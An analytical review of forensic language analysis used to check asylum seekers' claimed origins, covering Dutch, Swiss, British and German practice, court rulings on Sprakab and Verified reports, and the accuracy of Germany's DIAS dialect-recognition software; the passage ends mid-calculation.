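The score of eight to one is much less impressive given how the cases were selected. Applicants commission a counter-report when the first analysis has gone against them, so the IND had already rejected these claims. All eight applicants turned out to have given a false origin, so the IND could hardly have been wrong about the claim, and an analyst who rejected everyone would also have scored eight out of eight. If the IND had wrongly rejected truthful applicants, none of them would have been among the eight. Verrips (2011) replied to Cambier-Langeveld in *LADO and the pressure to draw strong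 conclusions*, and Wilson quotes her objection that the data contained "only false claimants" whom the agency had correctly identified. A fair test would need truthful applicants too. The full set of 124 included some, so it could have shown both kinds of error.

The selection of cases is less of an excuse for the counter-experts' errors. In five of the eight counter-reports, the expert leaned towards a false origin, in one case with near certainty. In two others, the expert said that the question could not be answered. The 2004 Guidelines recommend that answer when a language variety crosses a border, so counting it as an error seems harsh, although the IND got both cases right and its analyst may have heard something useful. Cambier-Langeveld concedes that counter-experts work at a disadvantage, since they see only rejected applicants and are often hired to raise doubts. In case 7, the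 IND itself used its strongest wording, "definitely", for the wrong country.

Fraser (2011), in a reply with the same main title, argued that the eight cases did not count against the Guidelines because the experts involved had not met their requirements. One was described only as a professor of Armenian studies. Cambier-Langeveld (2012), in *Clarification of the issues in language analysis*, answered that the cases did bear on the Guidelines. According to Wilson, she confirmed that all the counter-experts had training in linguistics, and added that the one who wrote two of the reports had played a key role in drafting the Guidelines. This weakens the idea that the right credentials guarantee a good analysis, but it doesn't establish that native competence is necessary, which was Verrips's other objection. Wilson defends Cambier-Langeveld by saying she never claimed this, but the 2010 paper's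 abstract states that proper analysis requires someone with native competence.

### Who should do the analysis?

An applicant can contest a report that names a vowel and cites a published description of where people use it, but can't contest a listener's impression. That is a good reason for linguists to want a linguist to make the judgement, and it has little to do with test scores. One of Hoskin's Palestinian listeners wrote that Arabs can pick out the Syrian dialect without being able to give a clear reason, which may be true but would be useless in an appeal. Fraser argued in 2009 that listeners' expectations and background knowledge shape what they hear, although the listeners believe they are judging the speech alone. LINGUA prefers linguists because many applicants have complicated life histories, and it considers linguists better able to work out how such a history affects a person's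 speech.

The other side points to the shortage of good descriptions and to Nolan's argument that even good ones leave out detail that native speakers hear. A specialist in syntactic theory may also have no skill in judging accents. At the British laboratory where French and Foulkes do forensic casework, newcomers who want a career in the field may train for up to two years, whatever their degrees.

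No known agency uses untrained native speakers, and LINGUA lets the native speakers who conduct its interviews pass their impressions to the linguist. Foulkes and colleagues argue that forensic analysts almost always need a native speaker's help when the language is not their own. They quote the linguist Peter Patrick's view that the question is "not whether, but how" to use native speakers' knowledge.

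In the Ghanaian drugs case, for example, Kofi Agyekum, a Ghanaian linguist, transcribed the Twi, and the British team checked that they could hear the same syllables. Agyekum had no background in phonetic analysis, so the team trained him to use its software and did the acoustic measurements itself. They spent about 200 hours on a one-hour recording, far more than an asylum agency could spend on each applicant.

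The experiments give good grounds for involving someone who grew up with the language variety, and none of them shows that a linguistics degree makes native speakers better at recognising it. Linguists may still be needed, because someone must also consider rival explanations and write a report that others can check. In Wilson's test, the phoneticians were the most inclined to give reasons for their doubts. Nobody has run a controlled test of the arrangement that the IND and Verified use, in which a trained native speaker works with a supervising linguist on a full interview.

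### How agencies test their own analysts

Cambier-Langeveld concluded in 2010 that nobody can infer a person's ability to judge origin from their degrees, language background or confidence, so testing is the only way to ensure good results. The later experiments support this, especially the finding that individual Nigerians varied very widely in this ability.

Agencies do test recruits, in different ways. Hoskin describes three of them:

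- The IND tests whether candidates can recognise language varieties by ear, and trains its analysts on recordings of speakers whose origin it has verified. It sometimes gives them "impossible" border cases to see whether they will admit that they cannot tell. Candidates who are too confident, or not confident enough, receive coaching.
- LINGUA gives prospective experts recordings from old cases, and assesses how well they argue and how they weigh the evidence. That tests the quality of a report, but a well-argued report can still name the wrong country.
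- Verified tests its recruits' feel for language and regularly has two analysts with the same background judge the same case.

Having two analysts assess each recording can catch carelessness, but two people with the same background may make the same mistake. Two Syrians could easily agree that a Jordanian comes from Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border. A better check would be to add recordings of speakers with documented histories to the ordinary workload, without telling the analysts which ones they are. No agency appears to have published results from such a check, or its analysts' scores on any proficiency test.

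Wilson tried to get such figures from outside by designing a study of five agencies for her later thesis. The IND supplied recordings, but she had to abandon the study because too few of the intended participants cooperated. There seems to have been little progress since Hoskin's thesis and the Nigerian comparison, and no controlled test of human origin analysts from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published.

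Agencies report how often they confirm claims, which people can easily mistake for a measure of quality. In 2016 the IND began asking everyone who claimed to be Syrian for a monologue of eight to ten minutes, which a native speaker would judge. A doubtful result leads only to a full analysis. The share of Syrian claims that the IND's analysts confirmed rose from 80% in 2014 to over 99% in 2018. Over 2018 and 2019, LINGUA confirmed only 8 of 14. The IND was by then testing everyone who claimed to be Syrian, most of whom probably were, while LINGUA may have seen only doubtful cases. Without ground truth, we can't tell from either figure how often the analysts were right. If 99% of the applicants were Syrian, an analyst could confirm 99% of claims without listening to the recordings and be right almost every time.

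### Speakers with nothing to hide

All of these experiments used cooperative speakers. The Ghanaians had no reason to exaggerate their accents, and the Jordanians were not trying to pass as Syrian. An applicant with a false claim has a strong motive to imitate an accent and may have had months to practise. Muhammad-Gombe and colleagues mention one York dissertation that addressed this problem. Jenkins (2016) asked listeners to distinguish genuine Scottish speakers from mimics. Scottish listeners did best, and linguists did no better than other people. This is encouraging evidence for using native listeners, but volunteers imitating an accent for a researcher have much less at stake than an asylum seeker.

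The speakers had also lived simpler lives than many applicants. None of the tests was designed to include people who had moved as children or spent years in a camp among speakers of another dialect, yet analysts seem most likely to wrongly reject applicants with these backgrounds.

In other respects the tests were harder than casework. Hoskin's listeners heard only a few sentences of a set story, although a single word, such as the Moroccan *bzaf*, was sometimes enough to reveal where a speaker was from. Verified's analysts get at least 15 minutes of free speech and can consult a colleague before the final report. Error rates in real cases could therefore be higher or lower than in these experiments, and it is not known which.

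Adding more listeners would not solve the shortage of speakers. The Syrian linguists accepted all ten people from Damascus, but even if they would reject a quarter of the city's speakers, a random sample of ten would include none of those speakers about once in 18 tries. To be 95% sure that the linguists would reject fewer than 1% of speakers from Damascus, a researcher would need to test about 300 without a single rejection, and then test a new sample for every other variety the agency claims to recognise.

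## Court rulings and reviews of analysts' reports

Judges have had to decide how far to trust origin analyses when no test scores for the analysts had been published. In Britain, two cases about Sprakab reached the Supreme Court, and the judgments quote the disputed reports at length. Linguists have also reviewed batches of reports by Sprakab, Verified and LINGUA. Judges and reviewers can identify bad reasoning in a report, but they can rarely tell whether its conclusion was wrong, because the applicant's true origin usually remains unknown.

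### How Sprakab worked

According to the UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014), a Sprakab analyst, who generally spoke the language, first listened to a recording of 20 to 30 minutes and noted features of interest. The analyst and a linguist then discussed those features and decided which ones pointed to an origin. Their report graded the conclusion as certain (for or against), "most likely", "likely" or "possibly".

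Sprakab did about 4,000 analyses a year and had done more than 40,000 since 2000, for governments including those of Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. Its manager, Pia Fernqvist, estimated that its analyses supported the applicant in about 60% of cases. This counts against the suspicion that the company told governments what they wanted to hear, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Sprakab had its own database of recordings, which Fernqvist believed was accurate but which outside researchers could not examine.

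### RB and the "little more" guidance

The first major British test concerned a woman known as RB, who arrived in June 2007. She said she came from the Somali island of Koyama and belonged to the Bajuni, a minority with its own variety of Swahili, Kibajuni. Sprakab interviewed her by telephone the same day and judged that she came from Kenya. An immigration judge agreed, but the High Court ordered a new hearing. It was concerned that nobody had told RB who the expert was, and that she had apparently given her evidence in Kibajuni, which the government said she did not speak.

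By the time of the new hearing, in February 2010, Sprakab had written four reports on RB, all pointing to Kenya, but the reports were not independent of one another. The Upper Tribunal's *RB (Linguistic evidence – Sprakab) Somalia* (2010) shows that the first three used the same half-hour recording, and that the teams overlapped. Analyst 249 worked on the first three reports, and analyst EA19 and linguist 04 worked on the last three. Only the fourth report used a new recording, and EA19 and linguist 04 had already concluded that RB was Kenyan before they assessed it.

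RB's own expert was Margaret Kumbuka, who taught Swahili at SOAS in London. She interviewed RB and concluded that RB was a Somali Bajuni from Koyama. Kumbuka also thought that Sprakab's interviewer had spoken broken Swahili with a heavy Kikuyu accent (Kikuyu is a Kenyan language), and that RB had probably adapted her speech to his. Sprakab replied that he was a native Swahili speaker who knew no Kikuyu. It said that he had mostly avoided Kibajuni so that RB could understand him wherever she came from.

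That was a sensible reason, but it meant Sprakab had looked for Kibajuni in a conversation its own interviewer conducted in Kenyan Swahili. In the second interview, which was better evidence, the interviewer spoke Somali Bajuni, and the analysts reported that RB used Bajuni words incorrectly and did not know some common ones.

Kumbuka died shortly before the hearing, so the judges heard Sprakab's staff under cross-examination but no linguist on the other side. They disbelieved RB, partly because of her own answers about Kibajuni. In guidance for future cases, they said that Sprakab's reports deserved "considerable weight", though Sprakab was not infallible, and that both sides must have the recording. They added that where a clear, detailed and reasoned analysis reached certainty or near certainty, "little more" would be needed to decide whether the applicant had the history claimed. The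 Court of Appeal broadly supported this approach in 2012.

### KY's report

The guidance soon affected a woman known as KY, who had arrived in November 2008. She said she was born in Mogadishu in 1988, moved at about three to Mahaday, also in southern Somalia, and never went to school. She also said she belonged to the Benadiri, or Reer Hamar, a minority group. Both sides agreed that she should get asylum if this was true.

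*M. AB. N. v The Advocate General for Scotland* (2013), a ruling by Scotland's highest civil court, the Court of Session, shows that the first immigration judge rejected KY's claim because of Sprakab's report. Without the report, the judge would have found her entirely credible, apart from a slight doubt about one answer, in which she called the Somali currency "Somali money".

Sprakab's team had based the report on an 18-minute telephone call. They ticked one box to show that her variety of Somali was "with certainty not in" Somalia and another to show that it was "with certainty in" Kenya. Under the heading for the language used, they wrote only "Somali". They listed some features of her pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, and stated that she did not speak the Reer Hamar dialect, as she had said she did. An attached sheet described three people by code number:

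- Analyst EA20 conducted the analysis. EA20 was born in Mogadishu, had not been in Somalia since 1990 and had a law degree. The sheet credited EA20 with two Somali dialects, neither of them Reer Hamar.
- Analyst EA17 confirmed the result. EA17 was a native speaker of Reer Hamar who had visited Somalia in 2008, with a degree in mathematics and chemistry.
- Linguist 04 approved the report. Linguist 04 had a master's degree in linguistics but no listed knowledge of Somali.

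Native speakers did well at recognising their own variety in the controlled tests, which gives some reason to take EA17 seriously. But EA17's judgement would support only the finding that KY did not speak Reer Hamar. People in Somalia speak many other varieties, so this would not show that hers was absent from the country. It would be even weaker support for the claim that she came from Kenya, and the sheet listed no knowledge of how Somali speakers in Kenya talk for any of the three. KY also said she had left Mogadishu as a small child, so her speech might have reflected Mahaday instead. But she had told the interviewer that she spoke Reer Hamar, and if EA17 was right, that was a reason to doubt her account.

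The team then judged her knowledge of the country deficient and wrote that it "sounds rehearsed for the occasion" because she gave no detailed descriptions. They added that she often hesitated and gave short answers, which would be unusual in a rehearsed account. They also noted that she first named Mahaday as her birthplace and then Mogadishu. A caseworker could reasonably have asked her about that, but it has nothing to do with dialect.

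Nine months later, a man known as MN received a similar report. After another 18-minute call, the analysts had again placed his speech in Kenya, not Somalia, with certainty. In the Court of Session, Lord Eassie compared the credential sheets from the two reports. EA20 now claimed knowledge of Reer Hamar and 1,000 completed analyses, up from 476. If both sheets were accurate, EA20 had done 524 analyses in nine months, or nearly three every working day. EA17's total was still 80. Nobody had signed either report. This suggests that either the analyses were hurried or the sheets were unreliable, though it doesn't show that the conclusions were wrong.

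### What the Supreme Court accepted and rejected

In 2009 a Scottish judge, Lord Macphail, ordered that KY's case be reconsidered without Sprakab's report. His criticisms of the report drew on the Language and National Origin Group's Guidelines. But by the time the Upper Tribunal heard the case, it had issued its guidance in RB, and the judge ruled that KY was "caught by that judgment". The same judge treated the guidance as binding in MN's case. The Court of Session reversed both decisions by two votes to one, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

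In May 2014 five justices unanimously dismissed the government's appeals. Lord Carnwath, who wrote the judgment, still accepted Sprakab's language method in principle. He held that the evidence in RB showed acceptable expertise and method, and that tribunals could rely on both unless the evidence in a particular case showed otherwise. He also did not object to a report being issued in a company's name.

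He objected to how the analysts had expressed their conclusions and how the tribunals had used them. He thought the "little more" guidance encouraged judges to prejudge the question. They had to examine a report critically even if the applicant had no expert to attack it, and weigh it by the strength of its reasoning and expertise, not by the analysts' confidence. He noted that two of the reports on RB had claimed certainty but the last and most detailed one apparently had not, and that nobody had explained the difference.

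Carnwath also wanted tribunals to be able to see the data behind a claim that people use a dialect or a word in a particular area. Sprakab's reports often left these data implicit. In KY's case, a reader could see which features the analysts had heard, but not how they knew those features were Kenyan. Without that information, nobody could estimate a likelihood ratio, even roughly.

He called it "essential" that the applicant's expert receive the recording. But because the government was using the report to attack the applicant's honesty, it also had to show that its experts were qualified. It could not just hand over the recording and leave the applicant to find someone to challenge those experts.

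Carnwath considered the remark about rehearsed knowledge "wholly inappropriate" because an expert must not act as an advocate. Sprakab could report on an applicant's knowledge of a place if it explained how its analysts knew the place and identified specific errors or gaps. It was for the tribunal to decide whether the applicant was convincing. By then Sprakab had changed its form to keep any assessment of knowledge separate from the language analysis.

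This last fault was enough to decide both cases. The government had conceded that the analysts had shown no expertise in Somali geography and culture, and Carnwath could not separate their comments on those subjects from the rest of the reasoning that the immigration judges had accepted. KY won outright because the government had no other evidence against her, while MN's case went back to the Upper Tribunal.

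The Supreme Court therefore never found that KY came from Somalia or that the analysts had misheard her. She may have been telling the truth, and Sprakab may have wrongly placed her in Kenya, but the judgment does not establish this, so her case is not a proven false alarm.

The approval of Sprakab's method is also limited, because "acceptable" here means acceptable as evidence, which is a lower standard than accurate. The approval rested on evidence about how the company trained its staff, divided the work and explained its conclusions. The judgment includes the number of analyses and Fernqvist's 60% estimate, but no figure for how often the analysts were right. Carnwath also acknowledged that the tribunal in RB had heard little direct evidence from critics.

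Carnwath was right that "certainty" should carry no special weight without evidence of how often analysts are right when they claim it. Without that evidence, the best a judge can do is examine the analyst's reasoning, but this is a poor substitute because it favours skill at arguing over accurate listening.

### Anonymous analysts and the safety of teams

Sprakab withheld its analysts' names, saying that disgruntled applicants had threatened some of them and that one had stopped working for the company as a result. In RB, the judges learned the witnesses' names but the applicant's side did not, and her lawyer made no reasoned objection. The Upper Tribunal thought it "virtually inconceivable" that not knowing an analyst's name would disadvantage anyone who could see the analyst's background and qualifications.

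The tribunal accepted that anonymity could in theory make the evidence less reliable. It answered that several people worked on each report, so no one person's opinion was decisive, and that the written reasons allowed others to check their work. These safeguards lowered the risk from an incompetent or corrupt employee.

The argument about teams depends on how independently their members work. Suppose two analysts each wrongly reject 10% of truthful applicants. If their errors are independent, they will both reject the same truthful applicant only 1% of the time. But if the second analyst usually defers to the first, or both misunderstand the same dialect, the figure could be close to 10%. Sprakab's second stage was a discussion, which works well for catching careless arguments but poorly for getting an independent judgement. A linguist who knew no Somali could ask an analyst for better reasons,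 but could hardly tell whether Somali speakers in Kenya talked as the analyst said.

The UK Supreme Court agreed that tribunals could let analysts remain anonymous, because the evidence came from a known company with known methods. But openness was the norm, and RB should not have made anonymity the default for every later case. Each tribunal had to decide whether the threat was real and whether the applicant would suffer. Carnwath suggested that analysts keep the same code number throughout their time at Sprakab, and that the company disclose the analysts' other related work and every time a court or tribunal had rejected their conclusions.

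The last suggestion would create a flawed track record, because a tribunal can reject a correct conclusion. Sprakab could instead have published each analyst's test scores under a permanent code number without endangering anyone, so the need for anonymity does not justify the lack of test scores.

### Nurse on the Bajuni reports

After the hearing in RB, the judges learned of much broader criticism of Sprakab. Derek Nurse, an emeritus professor in Canada who specialised in Swahili dialects, had reviewed about 50 of its reports from 2004 to 2010 and some 20 interview recordings. He criticised Sprakab's interviewing methods and stressed how fluid Bajuni language and society had become after years of upheaval. He concluded that it would be "unwise" to base any legal decision about whether someone was a Somali Bajuni on a Sprakab report.

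The tribunal declined to treat Nurse as an expert witness because his reports raised many disputed facts and nobody had cross-examined him. That was fair to Sprakab, but it meant that the court that wrote the general guidance heard no live evidence from a leading critic.

Nurse listened to recordings as well as reading reports, so his review could reveal features that Sprakab had missed or misinterpreted. His argument about fluidity is also serious. If speakers no longer use the dialect consistently, a truthful applicant may normally mix Bajuni and Kenyan forms. But Nurse did not know the applicants' true origins either, and the Dutch amnesty cases show that a well-qualified counter-expert can also be wrong. His review is good evidence that the reports were open to challenge, but it can't establish how many were mistaken.

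### Matras on fifty Syrian cases

In 2014 the Home Office also began using Verified. Verified's reports were longer than Sprakab's and cited many academic publications. They typically gave 30 to 50 examples for each of two hypotheses, whereas Sprakab's had given about ten in total. In *Duly verified?*, Matras (2018) examined 50 of Verified's reports, 25 on Arabic and 25 on Kurmanji, and argued that they only looked more scientific.

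All 50 applicants said they came from Syria. Verified had reported against all of them, the Home Office had refused them, and they had appealed with the help of a counter-report. Matras got the files from their lawyers. The sample can therefore be used to study how Verified justified its rejections, but not to estimate how often it rejected people wrongly.

The clearest example concerns an applicant from Qamishli. Verified listed examples of his Kurmanji and marked each as consistent or inconsistent with the dialect of the area. Matras counted them:

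| Part of the analysis | Examples | Consistent with the claimed dialect | Verified's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 17 | 9 | Inconsistent |
| Word endings | 16 | 8 | Consistent |
| Sentence structure | 9 | 7 | Consistent |
| Vocabulary | 3 | 0 | None given |
| Whole report | 45 | 24 | "Most likely inconsistent" |

More than half the examples were consistent with the applicant's claim, but the overall verdict went against him. The part on sounds had a slightly higher share of consistent examples than the part on word endings, yet the two parts received opposite verdicts.

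Counting examples is not a sound method either, because some features are much stronger evidence than others. Verified might therefore still have reached the right answer, but its report gave no weights, so a judge who read it could not work out how the examples led to the conclusion.

Verified then compared his speech with the south-eastern Kurmanji spoken in Iraq, leaving out some features and adding more examples of others. On this second list, 24 of 35 examples fitted that dialect. The two scores are not comparable, because Verified did not assess the same examples under both hypotheses.

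Some of the examples were wrong. In another case, Verified cited the applicant's *biçin* ("they go") as a sign of a regional change in which a long *u* becomes a long *i*. According to Matras, this form has a short *i* in every variety of Kurmanji, so it could not help distinguish Syrian from Iraqi Kurmanji.

Fourteen people wrote the 50 reports. All had degrees, but only one had specialised in phonetics and none knew Arabic or Kurdish. They relied on native speakers, none of whom had a linguistics degree. The same Syrian analyst often judged both languages, for applicants from places as far apart as Aleppo and Daraa. IAFPA accepts this kind of arrangement, but the mistake about *biçin* shows its weakness, because the supervising linguist could not have noticed it.

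Matras also found that Verified used Cairo as the comparison for every Arabic speaker. Hoskin and colleagues doubt that it chose Cairo for convenience, because it normally chose an alternative based on what the analyst heard. Matras found distinctively Egyptian forms in 11 of the 25 Arabic recordings, so Egypt was a reasonable alternative for those. He found none in the other 14, so it is hard to see why Egypt was the best alternative for them, unless Verified's analysts heard something that he missed.

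### The reply to Matras

Hoskin and colleagues could not settle such points because they could not check the cases. Matras declined several requests for the data, including one from the journal's editor, citing the applicants' confidentiality and Hoskin's former job at Verified. The Home Office did not release the material either. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a refugee's recording from the public, but it means readers have to trust Matras's account of the 50 cases, just as tribunals had to trust Sprakab's database.

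Matras does have a public database of Arabic and Kurdish dialects, which is a real improvement on that. But it is still small, and Hoskin and colleagues point out that it had only three speakers of Syrian Arabic and that 69% of its Kurmanji speakers had been to university.

The small database matters in the case that Matras presents as a model. An applicant said he came from Daraa. Verified found five features consistent with Cairo and five inconsistent, but reported that the evidence "somewhat" favoured Cairo. Matras compared about 100 of the applicant's phrases with recordings from Daraa and Cairo, and the examples he prints match Daraa almost word for word. This is strong evidence against Cairo, but Matras also concluded that the combination of features occurred only in southern Syria. Northern Jordan, just across the border, would have been a harder comparison, and several of the Syrians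 in Hoskin's experiment thought that Jordanian speakers came from Daraa.

Hoskin and colleagues also collected the conclusions of an unnamed counter-expert who worked on Dutch cases. These include "I am absolutely sure" and "without a doubt", and some place the applicant on a particular island or even in a particular village. Others rely on the applicant's local knowledge as well as language. The Supreme Court found the same faults in Sprakab's reports, but here they helped the applicant. Hoskin and colleagues want every expert to use a fixed scale of conclusions, so that a judge can see how strong each conclusion is relative to the others on the scale.

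They add that experts owe their first duty to the court, whoever pays them, and that the term "counter-expert" wrongly suggests a duty to oppose. British tribunals hold applicants' experts to this duty to the court. In *KS v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Mosby (2026) describes a case that involved no language analysis, in which the judge found that an expert for a Tajik applicant was simply advocating for him.

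In a news item, *Language analysis still under strain*, Verified praised the reply for describing the shortcomings of Matras's method and pointed out that Matras was not a native speaker of the languages he assessed. Verified did not mention that Hoskin and colleagues had also faulted it for failing to test an alternative from the start, and it did not answer any of Matras's examples.

Low prices may explain some of the poor reports. The Home Office paid about £1.2 million for 4,760 reports between 2014 and 2017, or roughly £252 each. Hoskin and colleagues estimate that a comparable forensic speech analysis takes one or two days and would cost £700 to £1,400 at the rates for experts in British criminal cases. They think the Home Office should at least double what it pays.

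### What the appeals show

Matras learned the outcome of nine of the 50 appeals, and the applicant had won eight. This 89% success rate is not an error rate for the analysts' reports, because the nine cases came from a group in which every applicant had lost, appealed and obtained a favourable counter-report, and the outcomes of the other 41 are unknown. A judge may also allow an appeal because a report is badly reasoned, as happened in KY's case, without establishing where the applicant came from.

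The judges' criticisms are more informative than the score. In May 2017 the Upper Tribunal considered an applicant who had moved from Syria to Egypt at 13. It objected that Verified had not explained why his time in Egypt could not account for the Egyptian features in his speech. In the Daraa case, a judge observed in March 2018 that Verified had not named any feature found only in Egyptian Arabic. Both criticisms concern a missing comparison, which a judge can notice without knowing Arabic.

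Judges are less reliable guides to method. The British judge in the Daraa case also called the practice of picking a second hypothesis "at least questionable". Four months later, a court in The Hague rejected a counter-report because the expert had tested only whether the applicants' speech matched their story. The court reasoned correctly that a match could have other explanations. The British judge had good reason to criticise the alternative hypothesis that Verified chose, but not to object to having one.

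### LINGUA's review of its own reports

The Swiss agency LINGUA invited outside researchers to review its work and gave them a large number of its reports, so they did not have to rely on cases that applicants had lost and appealed. The researchers drew on research into language testing, where validating a test means setting out each step from a person's performance to a conclusion and asking what supports that step. They produced a checklist of the questions an origin analysis should address and the evidence and methods needed to address them.

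A reviewer using a checklist like this would have caught many of the faults in the British cases. They would have asked what connected each feature in KY's report to Kenya, and how the analysts weighed 45 examples in the Qamishli report. A reviewer can ask such questions before the agency sends the report to an official, which is much better for a truthful applicant than winning an appeal years later.

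But the study assessed the quality of the arguments, not whether the conclusions were true. LINGUA also kept the full review and the handbook based on it for internal use, so outsiders can't tell how many reports had serious faults or whether the handbook has reduced them. Swiss courts give LINGUA's analyses more weight than ordinary evidence but do not class them as formal expert opinions, because LINGUA publishes neither the analyses nor the experts' names. According to *Analyses of origin*, a page from the Swiss migration authority (SEM), LINGUA has continued to discuss its methods with outsiders, including at a round table with forensic specialists in 2022.

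### British guidance since the ruling

The Home Office now meets several of the Supreme Court's demands. Its guidance of August 2026 entitles applicants to the recording and requires officers to include the full report with any refusal that refers to it. Officers must judge the weight of a report by its reasoning as well as its conclusion. The current five-step scale has no grade for certainty. Officers can also tell the supplier about circumstances that may have influenced an applicant's speech, which partly answers the complaint that life histories were ignored.

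Other changes are less favourable to applicants. The Home Office dropped the requirement for their consent on 17 October 2025. A lawyer who wants a translated word-for-word record of the interview must explain why it is needed, because it costs money.

The supplier tests an alternative origin only after rejecting the claimed one, which also makes false acceptances harder to notice. If an analyst decides that a Jordanian's speech fits Daraa, nobody has to check whether it fits Jordan just as well.

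The guidance has only one sentence on the quality of reports. It tells officers to send their questions to the Home Office's language analysis team, which then asks the supplier, and it does not mention testing the analysts. In answer to a February 2025 parliamentary question about how many people had received protection after the supplier judged their claimed origin false, the minister, Angela Eagle (2025), said in *Asylum* that the reports were additional evidence and that caseworkers did not use them on their own. That is a proper safeguard, but it did not protect KY, whose account the judge otherwise believed.

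The Home Office could find out more about the reports' accuracy than any court has. Its language analysis team stores all the reports and results centrally, and officials sometimes establish an applicant's nationality later, for example from fingerprints that match an earlier visa application. Comparing those cases with the old reports would give a first idea of how often "highly unlikely" was right. The sample would be biased towards people who had left such records, and so probably towards false claims. Officials would have to look separately for truthful applicants whose documents turned up later. The IND's 124 amnesty cases included both false claims and truthful ones.

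## The record of Germany's automatic dialect recognition

Germany has published some test scores for its automatic dialect recognition system, DIAS, though no agency appears to have published any for its human analysts. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) began using DIAS in 2017 and extended it nationwide in April 2018. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from the federal government's written answers to parliamentary questions from the party Die Linke, and from internal papers that the BAMF released under freedom of information law.

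### From a telephone call to a tick box

A British officer needs a specific reason to doubt a claim before ordering a test, but in Germany a missing passport is enough. An instruction to staff, BAMF's *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024), allows them to test any applicant aged 14 or over who has no valid identity document, or whose papers or statements they doubt. The applicant must speak, or claim to speak, Arabic, Dari or Farsi. A training guide, BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), and an article by Juliane Beck, Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), describe what happens:

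- When someone applies for asylum, a staff member enters the file number and the system rings an office telephone.
- The applicant takes the receiver and describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes.
- The software compares the recording with stored models of language varieties and reports probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.
- The staff member checks that the recording has enough speech and not too much noise, repeats it if necessary, and sends the report to the applicant's file.
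- The official who will decide the case reads the report before the asylum interview, and must raise any contradiction with the claimed origin so that the applicant can respond.
- The official ticks one of two boxes, "report supports applicant's statements" or "report does not support applicant's statements".

DIAS runs on Nuance Speech Suite, a commercial product. It condenses the sound of a recording into a list of numbers called an i-vector. It also uses statistics on sentence structure and on how often each speech sound occurs. Each stored model is a statistical summary of many recordings of one language or dialect. If the speech fits none of the languages or dialects in use, the report can give the result as "other language" or "other dialect".

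The staff member sees the dialect result on the same screen as the quality check, before deciding whether to repeat the recording. This design would let staff repeat the recording until they get the result they expect, though nothing suggests that they do. The BAMF could prevent such repeats by hiding the result until someone has accepted the recording.

In the last step, which matters more, the official has to turn the software's probabilities for dialects into a yes or no about the country the applicant claims to come from. The instruction sets no threshold for this and says only that no general ranking of the results is possible. Two officials could therefore tick different boxes for the same report.

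### Training data

In 2018 the government kept the number of recordings behind each model secret, because it thought the figures could help applicants deceive the software. It published them in August 2022, in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*:

| Variety | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 |
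| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 |
| Pashto | 5,404 |
| Farsi | 1,759 |
| Dari | 614 |

The manufacturer supplied a further 19 background models, for languages from Bulgarian to Vietnamese, which help the software to tell the main varieties apart.

Most of the training recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which sold the BAMF a package of Levantine Arabic in 2017 for €3,721.62. A few came from Clickworker, a company that pays people to do small tasks online, and the BAMF added its own anonymised recordings for Arabic. Verfassungsblog reports that linguists last properly checked the training data in 2023 and that the BAMF has bought no new data since.

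Half of the Arabic recordings are Levantine, which makes sense for an office where about half the people tested are Syrian. But these five labels cover the whole Arabic-speaking world. The Levantine label covers Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so the software cannot separate a Syrian from a Jordanian even when it works perfectly. The Syrian listeners in Hoskin's experiment tried to make that distinction and found it hard.

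### Recognition rates

According to the 2022 answer, the recognition rate for the Arabic dialects was about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and about 85% after the BAMF trained the models for the first time in 2021. The rate was 73.07% for the newly added Dari and Farsi models and 77.7% for Pashto. When asked for error rates, the government replied that there was no error rate "in the sense of the question" because the results were only an indication of origin.

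That reason is weak, because a system that recognises 85% of test recordings fails on the other 15%, whatever officials then do with the result. The government could rightly have said that this 15% is not the share of applicants whom the software wrongly contradicts, but then it should have measured that share.

The official figures about the past are also inconsistent. The other two answers are the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) and its *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023).

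| Date of answer | Recognition rate given for Arabic dialects |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | About 85%, with over 90% for Levantine |
| August 2022 | About 80% from 2017 to 2020, then about 85% |
| November 2023 | About 80% in 2017, then about 87% after training in 2023 |

If the rate was already 85% in 2018, the training in 2021 may not have improved it. If it was 80% until 2020, the government gave parliament too high a figure in 2018. The BAMF may have changed the test in between, which would explain the discrepancy, but then the figures would not be comparable over time.

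Only the 2018 answer explains how the BAMF measured the rate. It used several hundred Arabic recordings that language experts had validated and that were not part of the models. Keeping test recordings out of the models is good practice. But if "validated" means that an expert confirmed the dialect by listening, the rate measures agreement between the software and the experts. The government doesn't say whether anyone also knew where the speakers had grown up.

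With 400 recordings, a result of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the later rise to 87% could be due to chance. The margin for a single dialect would be about twice as wide. Because Levantine scored over 90% in 2018, when the average was 85%, some other dialects must have scored below 85%. The government has not published which ones, or which dialects the software mistakes for which.

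In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, the linguist Mark Liberman calls the idea of drawing bright lines between spoken Iranian Persian (Farsi), Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". The doubt seems strongest for Dari and Farsi, which are varieties of one language, and a recognition rate of 73% does little to remove it. Even a correct result can mislead, since an Afghan who grew up in Iran may well speak Farsi.

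The BAMF stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023, about nine months after adding the language. The published sources give no reason. Poor recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the recognition rate was lower for Dari and Farsi, and the BAMF still uses DIAS for both.

Meanwhile the BAMF was testing far more people. According to FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, it used the software 18,500 times in the first two years, 29,632 times in 2022, and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023.

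### Who is behind an unsupported claim?

In 2021, 22.5% of the reports did not support what the applicant had said. A rough calculation shows how many of those applicants could have been telling the truth. Suppose that truthful claims fail the test 15% of the time, in line with a recognition rate of 85%, and that false claims fail it 85% of the time. If *p* is the share of claims that are false, then

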